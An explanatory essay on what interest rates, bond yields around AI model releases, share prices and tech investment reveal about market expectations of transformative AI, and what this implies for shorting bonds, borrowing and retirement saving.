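Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises another objection, that "economic growth" isn't one thing. People who can buy ten times as much of what they already have may not care much about another dollar, but they might care a great deal if they could buy a new treatment that adds decades of healthy life, and they would want to have savings when it goes on sale. In the comments on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, one reader argues that new goods have historically slowed the decline in marginal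 utility without reversing it. On that view, low rates are still evidence that most investors don't expect transformative AI soon, though weaker evidence than the rule suggests. Another reader thinks longer lives could make money more valuable than it is today.

### One economist, two opposite predictions

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built two models of AI replacing human labor. Interest rates rise sharply in one and fall in the other.

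In the first model, AI takes over all work on the day it arrives, and productivity growth jumps from 1.8 to 30 percent a year. The supply of AI labor is fixed and goes to households according to the capital they own that day. In the baseline, a household with 10 percent more capital than average gets 10 percent more AI labor. Households therefore race to build up capital, but since they are all alike, nobody gets ahead. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, calculates the resulting rates using Cotra's forecast and one from the forecasting site Metaculus:

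| First-year interest rates | Cotra's forecast | Metaculus forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One-year rate without the race | 3.05% | 3.07% |
| One-year rate with the race | 9.85% | 16.34% |
| 30-year rate without the race | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| 30-year rate with the race | 12.22% | 12.47% |

Transformative AI is unlikely to arrive in the coming year, so the one-year rate barely moves unless households are racing to build up capital before it arrives. If they are, even a small chance of arrival affects the rate, because the capital a household holds on that day determines its income from then on.

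The race also changes why rates are high. Without it, households spend more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years, much as the Ramsey rule suggests. With it, they start by saving about 80 percent of output, a prediction that Maresca calls extreme. This saving lowers the return on capital, but interest rates stay high because bonds don't count in the race. A household that lends money gives up a claim on AI labor and wants interest to compensate.

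The result depends heavily on that detail. If bonds counted too, lending wouldn't put a household behind the others, and interest rates would follow the falling return on capital. Real bondholders are somewhere between these two cases, because they can sell their bonds and buy AI shares right up to the day AI arrives, but perhaps only at terrible prices.

Maresca's 2026 model gives the opposite result. Growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, but the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6 percent to over 20 percent. Many people in this model live on wages and can't invest in risky assets. When they expect AI to take their jobs, they pour money into safe assets "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power", as Blockworks' *AI could send interest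 rates higher* quotes the paper. Maresca says the two models "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

The models differ mainly in what frightened people can buy. In the 2025 model, everyone can own the capital that pays off when AI arrives, so bonds have to offer high interest to compete. In the 2026 model, many people can't own it, so bonds are their only protection. Most financial wealth belongs to people who can buy shares, which favors the 2025 model. But even they may want some bonds in case the profits go to companies they don't own shares in.

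In the 2026 model, expecting AI also lowers bond yields only slightly, at every maturity. If that model is right, yields would be about the same whether or not investors expected transformative AI, so the low rates of 2022 were not evidence of what investors believed.

Rates might also fall some time after AI starts to spread. In the model in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026), AI shifts income toward owners of capital, who save much of it, and their savings gradually lower the interest rate. An investor might therefore expect high rates during the boom and low ones later, which would make the yield on a 30-year bond a weaker sign of whether investors expect transformative AI.

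### What real yields show in 2026

The yield on ten-year inflation-linked American government bonds rose from about −1.1 percent in mid-2021 to about 1.9 percent in April 2026, according to the asset manager State Street. Most of the rise came too early to fit the Ramsey rule's prediction, although the direction is right. The yield had already reached 1.6 percent by the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release. It rose only another 0.3 percentage points over the next three years and four months, while AI systems improved enormously.

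If investors thought a bond would be worthless after transformative AI, a rise of 0.3 points in interest rates would mean they thought AI was about 3 percentage points more likely to arrive within ten years. If they thought a dollar would still do them half as much good as in a future without AI, it would mean about 6 points. Even the whole rise since 2021 would imply only about a 26 percent chance on the first assumption, and AI probably doesn't explain most of that rise. Chow and colleagues attributed the jump in 2022 mainly to inflation, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the central banks' response.

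Economists have had trouble explaining why rates then stayed up. Christensen and Rudebusch study the natural rate, the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have faded. Their four estimates of it exclude the extra return that investors demand for the risk of holding long bonds. The estimates rose by an average of 1.16 percentage points from their lows in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025. News about government budgets accounted for about a fifth of the rise, an effect too small to be statistically reliable, and Federal Reserve meetings accounted for none. Rates tended to fall around the release of new AI models. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle and suggest more study of global causes, such as a retreat from free trade and cross-border investment.

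Policymakers disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, expects companies to borrow heavily to invest in AI and households to save less as they anticipate higher wages. In 2025, he modestly raised his estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, thinks AI will lower costs so much that the central bank can keep rates lower for some time without causing inflation.

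Older forces also still hold interest rates down. The natural rate in advanced economies is now between about 0 and 1.2 percent, down from more than 7 percent in the early 1980s, according to a paper by the economist Lukasz Rachel that Brookings summarizes. Rachel attributes the decline partly to slow productivity growth and to longer lives, which make people save more for retirement. Forces of this size could easily hide the effect of a 10 percent chance of transformative AI, but not the 13 percentage points that the Ramsey rule predicts for investors who think it will probably arrive within five years. Such investors either don't set the price of bonds or expect to need their money afterward.

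### Why share prices are harder to read

AI companies have become very valuable, but Chow and colleagues argue in an appendix to their essay that investors' expectations are harder to judge from share prices than from interest rates. Expecting either a good or a bad outcome raises interest rates, but the two expectations push share prices in opposite directions, because extinction would make shares worthless. A fall in share prices could mean that investors have become more afraid of AI or that they now expect less from it.

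Even in the good outcome, shareholders may not get the profits, because a government might nationalize the company that succeeds, or that company might not be listed.

Higher interest rates can also lower the price of shares in companies whose profits are growing. A share whose dividends grow at a rate g forever is worth 1/(r − g) times its yearly dividend, roughly speaking. If the whole economy grows at the same rate, the Ramsey rule gives r = ρ + σg, so

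price/dividend = 1/(ρ + (σ − 1)g)

With ρ = 0.01 and σ = 1, the share is worth 100 times its dividend whether growth is 2 or 30 percent, because the higher interest rate exactly cancels the faster growth. With σ = 2, this multiple falls from about 33 to about 3 as growth rises from 2 to 30 percent. With σ = 0.9, it rises from 125 to 200 as growth goes from 2 to 5 percent. Economists don't agree on the value of σ, so they can't say whether faster growth should raise or lower stock prices.

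One commenter on the appendix replied that investors should compare chip companies with the rest of the market. Both groups of shares face the same interest rates, so a rise in the relative price of chip shares suggests that investors expect AI to be unusually profitable. This largely solves the interest rate problem, and the gains in AI shares since then seem to support the commenter's suggestion. But demand for AI shares as a hedge can also raise their relative price, as in Chen's model, and the comparison reveals little about whether investors expect extinction, which would destroy both groups of companies. It also can't easily distinguish transformative AI from a very profitable product, because Nvidia's shareholders could do extremely well in an economy that still grows by 3 percent a year.

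## What happens to bond prices when new AI models are released?

Budgets, wars and central banks all move interest rates, so the level of rates gives only a rough idea of what investors expect from AI. An event study gets around part of this problem by measuring how prices change around dates when investors learned something new. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this for American government bonds and the release dates of AI models. In the latest version, from July 2026, yields fall around releases, mainly when forecasters also predict an earlier arrival of general AI. Chow and colleagues argue that yields would rise if investors came to expect AI to make them rich or kill them soon.

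Bond prices rise when yields fall. A yield drop of 0.1 percentage points makes a ten-year bond worth about 1 percent more. MIT Sloan's summary, *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, mistakenly refers to "falling bond prices". Blockworks reported that the two economists took lower yields as a possible sign of "higher odds of an AI apocalypse", but in their model lower yields go with lower odds.

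### How the study works

Andrews and Farboodi chose Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI because their models most consistently ranked highest on Arena, a leaderboard where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer. These companies released major new versions of their main models on 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025. The study tracks yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after it. It starts before the release because outsiders sometimes see a model early. For example, the evaluator METR had access to a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

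Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so many of these windows overlap. The same day might come two days after one release and three weeks before another. A regression divides up each day's change in yields:

change in yield = a(j₁) + a(j₂) + … + other news

Each release within 30 trading days has its own term, where j is the number of days since that release (negative if it hasn't happened yet). Adding up the a's from day −30 to day +30 gives the total change around a typical release. The method assumes that all releases have the same effect and that overlapping effects add up, which Andrews and Farboodi admit is an imperfect solution.

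Plenty of other news moved bonds in these three years, so the fall could be a coincidence. To check, the two economists used a permutation test. A computer repeats the whole calculation 5,000 times, each time with a new set of random dates, as many in each calendar year as there were real releases. If few of the random sets produce a change as large as the real one, coincidence is a poor explanation. The test works only if companies don't time their releases around other events that move bonds, or in response to one another. A second test allows for such responses by keeping the release dates and shifting the yields forward or backward by up to 199 trading days. It has to leave out releases after early July 2025, so it is less likely to detect a real effect.

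A new model can also disappoint, so Andrews and Farboodi sorted the releases using Metaculus, where users predict when the first general AI will arrive. Over the three weeks before and after a release, the median forecast moved closer to the present in 17 cases and further away in 13.

### How large and how certain the fall is

On average, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release. They began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release, which early access and leaks could explain. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too.

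Each p-value in the table is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed for that group of releases, if releases had no effect. The p-values are adjusted because testing many maturities makes a false positive more likely.

| Releases | Random dates, 3 weeks either side | Random dates, 6 weeks | Shifted yields, 3 weeks | Shifted yields, 6 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
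| 17 with good news about progress | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with bad news | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The result is clear only for the good-news releases, and the evidence is stronger over three weeks than over six. Over three weeks, the ten-year real yield also tended to fall further when the Metaculus forecast moved further toward the present, with a rank correlation of 0.61. Over six weeks, the correlation was only 0.22 and could easily be due to chance.

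Leaving out any one release changes the result little, even GPT-4's, which came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and sent investors into safe bonds. Leaving out two or three never reverses the fall in yields, although some combinations make it statistically insignificant. The fall in long-term yields was also unusually large compared with their moves around Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports and big technology conferences.

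Oddly, yields didn't rise around the disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases weren't really bad news. On another Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the average forecast rose by 0.5 percentage points around the 13 disappointing releases and by 1.3 points around the other 17. But that forecast has stayed above 95 percent since the autumn of 2023, so nearly all of this evidence comes from the first few releases.

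### Less growth, or less fear?

Suppose first that everyone shares in economic growth and can trade freely. The interest-rate rule then implies that yields fall if investors expect slower growth or see a smaller chance of an outcome that makes money worthless, whether extinction or limitless abundance. Andrews and Farboodi found that the real interest rates implied by bond prices for the period 10 to 20 years ahead fell by 0.098 percentage points around the average release. If investors changed their minds only about growth, they expected consumption to grow 0.049 points a year more slowly. This figure is half the fall in rates because the model assumes that σ, the effect of growth on interest rates, is 2. If investors changed their minds only about extreme outcomes, their estimate of the yearly chance of one fell by 0.098 points. Greater uncertainty about growth could also lower yields,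 but it would lower the more distant rates most, and the study found no sign of that.

Either number looks small for one release, but the total for all 30 looks implausible. It would be a 1.47-percentage-point drop in yearly consumption growth, which is most of the growth that rich countries normally have, or a 2.93-point drop in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. For the chance to fall that far, investors in late 2022 would have had to think it was at least 2.93 percent a year, or about 26 percent over a decade.

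Real yields also didn't fall over these years, so if releases lowered yields by anything close to three points, other news must have raised them by more. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) reports that long-term yields had reached multiyear highs by September. Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026) reports that some bond managers blame AI companies, whose enormous borrowing competes with the government's. MSCI doubts that this borrowing explains much of the rise.

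### Taking out the futures in which money is worthless

A future dollar is worth more to investors if they fear extinction less or expect less growth, so the price of a single bond can't show which of the two has changed. Andrews and Farboodi learn more by comparing two bonds that pay on the same date.

Let M be the value today of one dollar's worth of goods on that date. M is zero if everyone is dead by then, or so rich that money no longer matters, and p is the chance of this. An asset that pays Y on that date is worth

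E[M × Y] = (1 − p) × E[M × Y, given M > 0]

The price of a second asset that pays on the same date contains the same factor (1 − p). Dividing one price by the other cancels this factor, so the ratio depends only on scenarios in which money still has value.

The study uses an ordinary Treasury bond, which pays a fixed number of dollars, and an inflation-linked one, which pays a fixed amount of purchasing power. Suppose the ordinary bond would cost $50 and the inflation-linked one $65 if investors were certain that money would keep some value.

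| What investors believe | Ordinary bond | Inflation-linked bond | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance that money becomes worthless | $40.00 | $52.00 | 0.77 |
| 10% chance | $45.00 | $58.50 | 0.77 |
| 10% chance, and lower inflation than before | $46.80 | $58.50 | 0.80 |

From the first row to the second, both prices rise and both yields fall, but the ratio stays the same. In the real data, the ratio rose around releases for maturities of nine years or more, and the statistical evidence was strongest for the longest bonds. A change in investors' views about the chance that money becomes worthless can't explain that rise by itself, so they probably also expected less inflation in the distant future.

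This is still consistent with large changes in the fear of extinction. In the last row of the table, a smaller chance of extinction explains the whole rise in the price of the inflation-linked bond, and the ratio moves only because expected inflation also fell. The real data could have the same explanation. The ratio also can't distinguish extinction from abundance, because money is worthless in both.

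Fear of a catastrophe that people would survive lowers yields. Falling yields could therefore mean that investors fear extinction less, or that they fear a survivable catastrophe more.

Share prices provide a weak check. If a share costs 33 times its yearly dividend, cutting the yearly chance of extinction by 0.098 percentage points should raise its price by about 3 percent. Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting unusual movement in the S&P 500 or in Nvidia's shares around the releases. But shares often move by more than 3 percent in an ordinary month, so the study could have missed a gain that small.

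It would also be strange if fear of extinction eased most after the releases that seemed to bring powerful AI closer. Investors may have been reassured each time a new model did no great harm, but the bond data don't confirm this.

### If AI is good for growth

Yields could also fall because investors expect AI to speed up economic growth. In Maresca's 2026 model, for example, workers who fear for their wages buy safe bonds even though the economy is growing faster.

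The savings of the rich may matter more than those of workers. But in the current version of Caballero's model, they lower the interest rate only once the economy has built up a lot of AI capital. Optimism about AI raises the rate at first, because companies want to invest more and the owners of capital have to put off consumption to fund that investment. The later drop in the rate could explain a fall in 30-year yields, but it doesn't explain well why yields on inflation-linked bonds fell most at short maturities around the good-news releases.

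The economists Kung, Lustig and Paron think AI makes government debt safer. When the economy grows faster, the government collects much more tax but spends only a little more, which leaves more money to pay its debts. According to their paper's abstract, which Lewis (2026) reprints in *Money Supplies*, 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth would make Treasury bonds worth 1.3 trillion dollars more, or 4.2 percent of their market value. That corresponds to a 0.71-point fall in yields. At this rate, investors would need to expect only about 0.014 points of extra growth for yields to fall by 0.1 points, so the theory doesn't require the huge changes in expectations that the simple model does.

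But the government may not keep the money. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a blog post about their paper, Kung, Lustig and Paron warn that Congress might give it away in tax cuts, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s. AI could also shift income from wages to profits, which the United States taxes more lightly, so the Budget Lab at Yale expects an AI boom to help the budget less than earlier booms did, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, a Brookings working paper, adds that longer lives could raise pension spending and an AI arms race could raise defense spending.

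If government debt had become safer, it should also have become cheaper to insure. Andrews and Farboodi checked credit-default swaps on the US government and found no strong pattern around releases. This counts against the theory, but not decisively, because a government that can print dollars is more likely to let inflation shrink its debts than to default, and the swaps don't cover inflation. The fall in long-run expected inflation fits the theory better, although lower expected inflation can't explain why yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too.

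### Open and closed models

The companies in the main study keep their best models "closed", meaning that the models stay on the companies' own computers. Other developers, such as Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, have released "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, modify and run. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) adds more open-weight models to an earlier version of the study, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed releases. By 15 trading days after a release, the 30-year yield was 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points lower if the model was closed and 0.11 to 0.15 percentage points higher if it was open.

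Together, the 47 releases had almost no effect, because the rises and falls roughly cancel out. This would resolve the puzzle of the implausible totals. The evidence is stronger for the fall after closed releases than for the rise after open ones, which in some tests is hard to distinguish from the movement around random dates.

The two studies disagree about whether good news matters. Björkegren found no clear difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast closer and those that moved it away, or between Chinese and other open models. But about half the models in his sample are open, while Andrews and Farboodi's main sample includes only closed models. When they added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, yields still fell around good news, but the evidence was weaker.

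If the difference between open and closed models is real, it is hard to explain with Kung, Lustig and Paron's theory. An open model that makes the economy more productive should also raise tax revenue, so yields should fall after both kinds of release. Theories about who gains from AI explain the difference better, since closed models may leave most of the profit with a few companies while open ones spread it more widely.

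Fear of catastrophe could also produce the pattern. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, has called releasing models openly "sheer catastrophe", because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copied it. If investors agreed, an open release would raise their estimate of the chance of extinction, which would raise yields. But this worry is found mainly among people who work on AI safety, and bond traders seem more likely to be thinking about profits.

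### What the companies' own spending implies

AI companies' investments also indicate what they expect. The five largest American technology companies spent 380 billion dollars on data centers and other investments in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 are about twice that. Wachter and Wachter (2026) argue in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match their spending, so their plans show how large a boom they expect.

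In Wachter and Wachter's model, the investment planned through 2027 makes sense if a boom multiplies the AI sector's productivity by about 2.7. They then assume a 50 percent chance of another such boom in each of 2028 and 2029. Depending on how many booms occur, AI adds 5 to 58 percentage points to total economic growth by 2030. Expected long-term growth is about 7 percent a year.

The safe interest rate still rises by only about half a percentage point. Under the simple rule with σ = 1, which matches the model's assumptions, it would rise by about five points if growth went from 2 to 7 percent. The rise is smaller in the model because investors know the boom may not arrive, and their demand for safe assets in case it doesn't holds the rate down. The extra return that shares must offer over safe assets rises by about 3 points. If the model is right, real yields could look much as they did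 in early 2026 even if investors expected AI to more than triple the economy's growth rate.

The estimate depends on companies investing the right amount. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* notes that Wachter and Wachter assume companies keep building until one more data center would earn no extra profit, and that the result also depends on assumptions about competition and the chance of a boom. In this model, a company that builds too much because it fears falling behind its rivals would look like one with good reason to expect a boom. The model also can't explain why yields fall when an impressive new AI system comes out, because better prospects for AI slightly raise the safe rate in the model.

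## Should someone who expects transformative AI soon bet against bonds, borrow or save less?

Someone who thinks bond markets underestimate the chance of transformative AI can bet that interest rates will rise, borrow while rates are low, or save less. The bet on rates pays only if other investors change their minds in time. Borrowing or saving less works even if other investors never change their minds, but it leaves a person poorer if AI takes longer than expected.

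### Betting against long bonds

Chow and colleagues suggest shorting LTPZ, a fund of long-term inflation-linked American government bonds. The fund had a duration of 20 years when they wrote in January 2023, so its price would fall by roughly 20 percent for each percentage point that yields rose. In their model, Cotra's forecast implies a rise of about 3 points, which would cut the price by about 60 percent.

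That estimate is too high for such a large move, because duration shrinks as yields rise. A single payment due in 20 years loses 44 percent of its price when its real yield rises from 1.6 to 4.6 percent. A short seller would still gain $44 for every $100 of bonds sold.

The essay also estimates how much bondholders would lose across the whole market. Private investors held about 17 trillion dollars of American government bonds with an average duration of four years, so a 3-point rise in yields would cost them 12 percent, or about 2 trillion dollars. Bonds that mature in more than ten years account for just over half of that loss, so it would still be at least 1 trillion dollars if only their yields rose. Informed traders could not collect these losses as profit, because nobody can short more than a small part of the market without moving the price.

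Small investors can buy a fund that shorts bonds for them, so they never face a margin call. On a day when long-term government bonds lose 1 percent, TBF gains about 1 percent, TBT about 2 percent and TTT about 3 percent. If the bonds have a duration of 18 years and yields rise by 3 percentage points, TTT returns 162 percent by the essay's simple arithmetic.

These multiples apply to each day separately, so over longer periods the funds lose money when prices swing back and forth. Suppose bonds drop 5 percent one day and recover fully the next. The triple fund goes from 100 to 115 and then down to 96.8, although bonds are back where they started. The table gives the losses from such swings when bond prices have a volatility of 15 percent, before interest and fees.

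| Fund | Essay's estimate of the gain if yields rise 3 points | Loss over a year in which bonds end where they began | Loss over five such years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single short (TBF) | 54% | 2% | 11% |
| Double short (TBT) | 108% | 7% | 29% |
| Triple short (TTT) | 162% | 13% | 49% |

If yields climbed steadily, the daily resetting would add to the gain instead. The triple fund therefore suits someone who expects the market to price in transformative AI within months. All three funds also bet against ordinary bonds, so they lose money if expected inflation falls, even when real rates don't move.

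### What the trade has earned

Shorting inflation-linked bonds has earned little so far. The ten-year real yield rose only from 1.6 to about 1.9 percent between the end of 2022 and April 2026, which lowered the price of a ten-year inflation-linked bond by about 3 percent relative to one with an unchanged yield. A short seller also had to pay the bond's interest to its lender. At 1.75 percent a year, the midpoint of the two yields, this came to about 6 percent after inflation over the period. The short seller therefore lost about 3 percent in total if the cash from the sale only kept up with inflation, and gained about 3 percent if it earned as much as the bond paid.

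A position with a duration of 20 years would have gained about 6 percent from the same rise in yields, before interest. MSCI reported in September that long-term yields had since reached multiyear highs, so anyone who stayed short until then probably did better. But even a 1-point rise would have produced less than half of the 44 percent the trade was supposed to earn.

The same trade did far better just before the essay appeared. Chow and colleagues note that the 30-year real yield rose from −0.4 to 1.6 percent during 2022, enough to cut the price of a payment due in 20 years by about a third. That rise probably had little to do with AI, so a short seller could have made a fortune in 2022 and almost nothing since, regardless of whether they were right about AI.

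Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell around model releases, so AI news may even have hurt a bet against bonds. If yields fall by 0.1 percentage points, someone shorting bonds with a duration of 20 years loses about 2 percent.

### Can the winner use the money?

The essay warns that bond prices could rise before they fall, forcing a short seller to close the position, or that AI could kill everyone overnight, before the market corrects. It argues that anyone who refuses the trade for the second reason must believe both that takeoff will be very fast and that traders won't see it coming.

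There are other good reasons not to bet against bonds. One reader of the essay worried about being right too late, and ending up with "8-figure assets but 3 years left of (normal) life". The gains could also arrive just as AI makes everyone rich, when extra money would matter less. And if people lose their wages to AI without becoming rich, frightened savers may buy safe bonds and push yields down, as in Maresca's 2026 model. The short position would then lose money just as its owner lost their income, adding to the loss instead of hedging it.

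Suppose the position costs 1.5 percent a year in fees and lost interest, and yields either rise by 3 points at the end of five years or don't change. The position costs 7.5 percent in total and gains 44 percent before costs if yields rise, so it breaks even if the chance of the rise is about 17 percent. If a dollar does the investor only half as much good after the rise, the break-even chance is about 29 percent.

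### Borrowing against the future

A borrower gets the money at the start, so it makes no difference whether the market ever comes to agree with them. Chow and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a 50 percent chance that humanity will be extinct next year and can borrow 10 dollars at zero interest. They can spend the 10 dollars now and will repay it only if they are alive, so the loan costs them 5 dollars on average. At 100 percent interest they would repay 20 dollars half the time, or 10 dollars on average, so they should want to borrow at any rate below that.

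The person in the example should still limit their borrowing, because each dollar they borrow leaves them poorer if they survive. Someone with log utility who earns 50,000 dollars in each of two years should borrow about 16,700 dollars in the first if the chance of extinction in between is 50 percent, but only about 1,300 if it is 5 percent.

Households also can't borrow at the government's rate. The next table uses made-up but ordinary loan rates and assumes a person who would be willing to borrow at 5 percent if they had no fear of AI. Extinction and great abundance have the same effect here, because the borrower would either be dead or rich enough to repay the loan easily.

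| Loan | Interest rate | Yearly chance of extinction or abundance needed to make borrowing worthwhile | The same chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | 6% | 0.9% | 9% |
| Personal loan | 12% | 6.3% | 48% |
| Credit card | 22% | 13.9% | 78% |

Borrowing on a credit card in expectation of transformative AI therefore makes sense only for someone nearly certain that it will arrive soon. A personal loan is also a poor bet on anything more than a few years away, because the borrower starts repaying it immediately and usually finishes within five years.

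A fixed-rate mortgage is much better suited to this purpose. Someone who borrows 100,000 dollars for 30 years at 6 percent pays about 600 dollars a month and still owes about 84,000 after ten years. If the world ends then, their payments, discounted at 6 percent, will have been worth 54,000 dollars at the time of borrowing, and they will never pay the remaining 46 percent of the loan's cost.

The mortgage is also a bet against bonds that can't trigger a margin call. If mortgage rates jump from 6 to 9 percent soon after the loan begins, the remaining payments on the 100,000-dollar loan are worth only about 74,500 dollars at the new rate, a gain of about 25,500 dollars for the borrower. If rates fall instead, American homeowners can usually refinance. A homeowner who expects transformative AI therefore has a reason not to pay off a cheap fixed-rate mortgage early, and acting on it costs nothing.

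But a mortgage requires monthly payments, and a borrower who loses their job to AI could lose the house as well. The mortgage bet therefore works well if AI brings extinction or abundance, but badly if ordinary people lose their incomes. It also works badly if AI pushes down wages and prices generally, because the monthly payment stays fixed in dollars.

If the forecast is entirely wrong, the borrower still owes the money. At 12 percent annual interest, an unpaid debt of 50,000 dollars grows to about 155,000 in ten years. Bankruptcy might cancel part of it, but the borrower can lose their home and their access to credit. Borrowing with the intention of defaulting also cheats the lender. The argument for borrowing assumes that the borrower will repay in every future where money still matters.

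### Borrowing to give

Chow and colleagues suggest that donors with short timelines borrow to fund AI safety research now, as an alternative to spending the money on "wild parties". They call this "impatient philanthropy", a play on the economist Philip Trammell's case for patient philanthropy. Trammell argues that donors who care equally about all generations should invest for a long time and give later, when their money has grown. Donors who think there may be no later chance to give have a reason to give now.

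A donor who plans to give 10,000 dollars a year for ten years and can borrow at 8 percent could instead give about 67,000 dollars today and use the ten planned payments to repay the loan. The safety field would get 33,000 dollars less in total but have the money sooner. Borrowing is worthwhile if a dollar for safety research loses more than 7.4 percent of its usefulness each year. This would be the case if the chance that AI arrives and makes further research pointless were above 7.4 percent a year, or about 54 percent over ten years. For a donor who can sell investments that earn 5 percent instead of borrowing, the threshold is 4.8 percent a year, or about 39 percent over ten years.

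Early research may also be worth more because later researchers build on it. But donors will know better what to fund once they have seen more advanced systems, and a mission hedger hopes to have far more money to give if AI moves quickly. A donor who borrows also loses the freedom to stop giving, and committing to ten years of payments is a serious risk for someone whose job AI threatens. Despite its slogan, the essay recommends only that donors compare the rate at which they can borrow with the rate at which they discount the future, not that they redo all their plans.

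### How much to save for retirement

The debate about retirement grew in January 2026, after Elon Musk said that people needn't worry about saving for it because AI would soon create so much wealth. Fortune (2026) reported his prediction alongside a survey in which fewer than half of Americans said they could cover a $2,000 expense from savings. Musk also warned that high universal income might bring social unrest.

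Economists objected to the advice. The Pension Research Council's *Why Optimism Isn't a Retirement Strategy* (2026) quotes the Wharton professor Olivia Mitchell, who calls the advice risky. Schrager (2026), in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, calls herself an AI optimist but argues that the purpose of saving is to prepare for a future nobody can predict. In her column, which Advisor Perspectives (2026) also carried, she says savings would be essential if the data centers didn't pay off, shares fell for years and the government struggled to pay for pensions. She concedes that nobody would need savings if AI killed everyone, but says people shouldn't base their retirement plans on that possibility.

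People who take short timelines seriously mostly conclude that they should save less but not stop saving. In *Rational retirement plans*, an older discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant argues for this position because reaching old age with nothing is so bad. Denkenberger (2025), in *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, suggests estimating the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before you retire, and saving that percentage of what you would normally save.

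The rule is easy to test on an example. A 45-year-old earns 50,000 dollars a year and will work for 20 more years, followed by 20 years of retirement with a public pension of 20,000 a year. Savings just keep up with inflation, utility is logarithmic, and AI, if it comes, arrives on the day of retirement. If savings will matter with probability q, the best amount to save each year, s, satisfies

1/(50,000 − s) = q/(20,000 + s)

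In an ordinary world, q is 1 and s is $15,000, which leaves $35,000 to spend every year for life. Extinction and abundance both lower q. The last row of the table adds a 10 percent chance of displacement, in which most people lose their wages and a government short of tax revenue halves the pension.

| What the world will be like at retirement | Best yearly saving | Denkenberger's rule |
|---|---|---|
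| Certainly ordinary | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| 90% ordinary, 10% extinction or abundance | $13,200 | $13,500 |
| 50% ordinary, 50% extinction or abundance | $3,300 | $7,500 |
| 50% ordinary, 40% extinction or abundance, 10% displacement | $7,700 | $7,500 |

Someone who sees a 10 percent chance of extinction or abundance should hardly change their plans, so Schrager's advice is about right for most people. At 50 percent, they should change their plans drastically, but adding a small chance of displacement more than doubles the amount they should save. This is because displaced people would still be alive and have little to live on besides what they own.

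Denkenberger's rule works well in the last row partly by luck. Without a public pension, the worker would save 25,000 dollars a year in an ordinary world and 16,700 at even odds of extinction or abundance, but the rule gives 12,500. Denkenberger himself says a fuller calculation would probably result in somewhat more saving than his rule.

Denkenberger's post makes exceptions for people who expect AI to take their job soon and for those whose employer matches their contributions. With a dollar-for-dollar match, saving can be worthwhile even if there is a 50 percent chance that the money will never matter. Young people can also revise their plans as they learn more, he notes, but someone in their fifties has less time to catch up. If AI hasn't transformed the economy by the time they retire, the worker in the example who saves 3,300 dollars a year has to live on 23,300 a year, half of what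 they spent before.

People who might lose their jobs to AI have a reason to save in shares, as in the earlier example of the translator, preferably in an account they can use before retirement age. One commenter on the post, a computer science student, plans to buy AI shares as soon as he has money to save, and expects thousandfold returns for people who hold them. A thousandfold gain from its public offering price would make Anthropic worth about 1,100 trillion dollars, roughly ten times the world's current annual output. The economy would have to be so large that most shareholders might no longer need the money.

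Denkenberger advises people who save less not to spend the extra money on a bucket list, because those things will become cheaper and easier if AI goes well. He would rather donate the money while donations can still make a difference.

### Do people who expect to die early save less?

The case for spending more assumes that people plan around how long they expect to live. Some of the best evidence comes from Malawi, where free AIDS drugs began to reach rural clinics in 2004. Baranov and Kohler, in *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment*, compared people who lived at different distances from a clinic, before and after treatment became available there. Living half as far away, which meant about 6 kilometers closer for the average person, raised the share of people with any savings by 10 percentage points and added about 0.3 years to their children's schooling.

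People without HIV responded in much the same way, so better health among patients doesn't explain the result. Instead, people had come to expect to live about six years longer. Baranov and Kohler point out that, in theory, this could raise or lower saving, since people who expect more healthy years of work may need to save less. They estimate that each extra year of expected life raises the saving rate by 0.2 percentage points. If that held for much larger changes, someone who came to expect 30 fewer years of life would lower their saving rate by only 6 percentage points.

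A second study from Malawi gives the argument only limited support. *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviors* (Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized experiment with adults aged 45 and over, who tend to be far too pessimistic about their chances of survival. People in the chosen villages watched three short videos about how Malawians now live longer and saw statistics for their own age and sex. A year later, they were spending 24 percent more on farm tools than the comparison group and owned 1.4 more animals, mostly chickens. The experiment had no clear effect on their savings in money.

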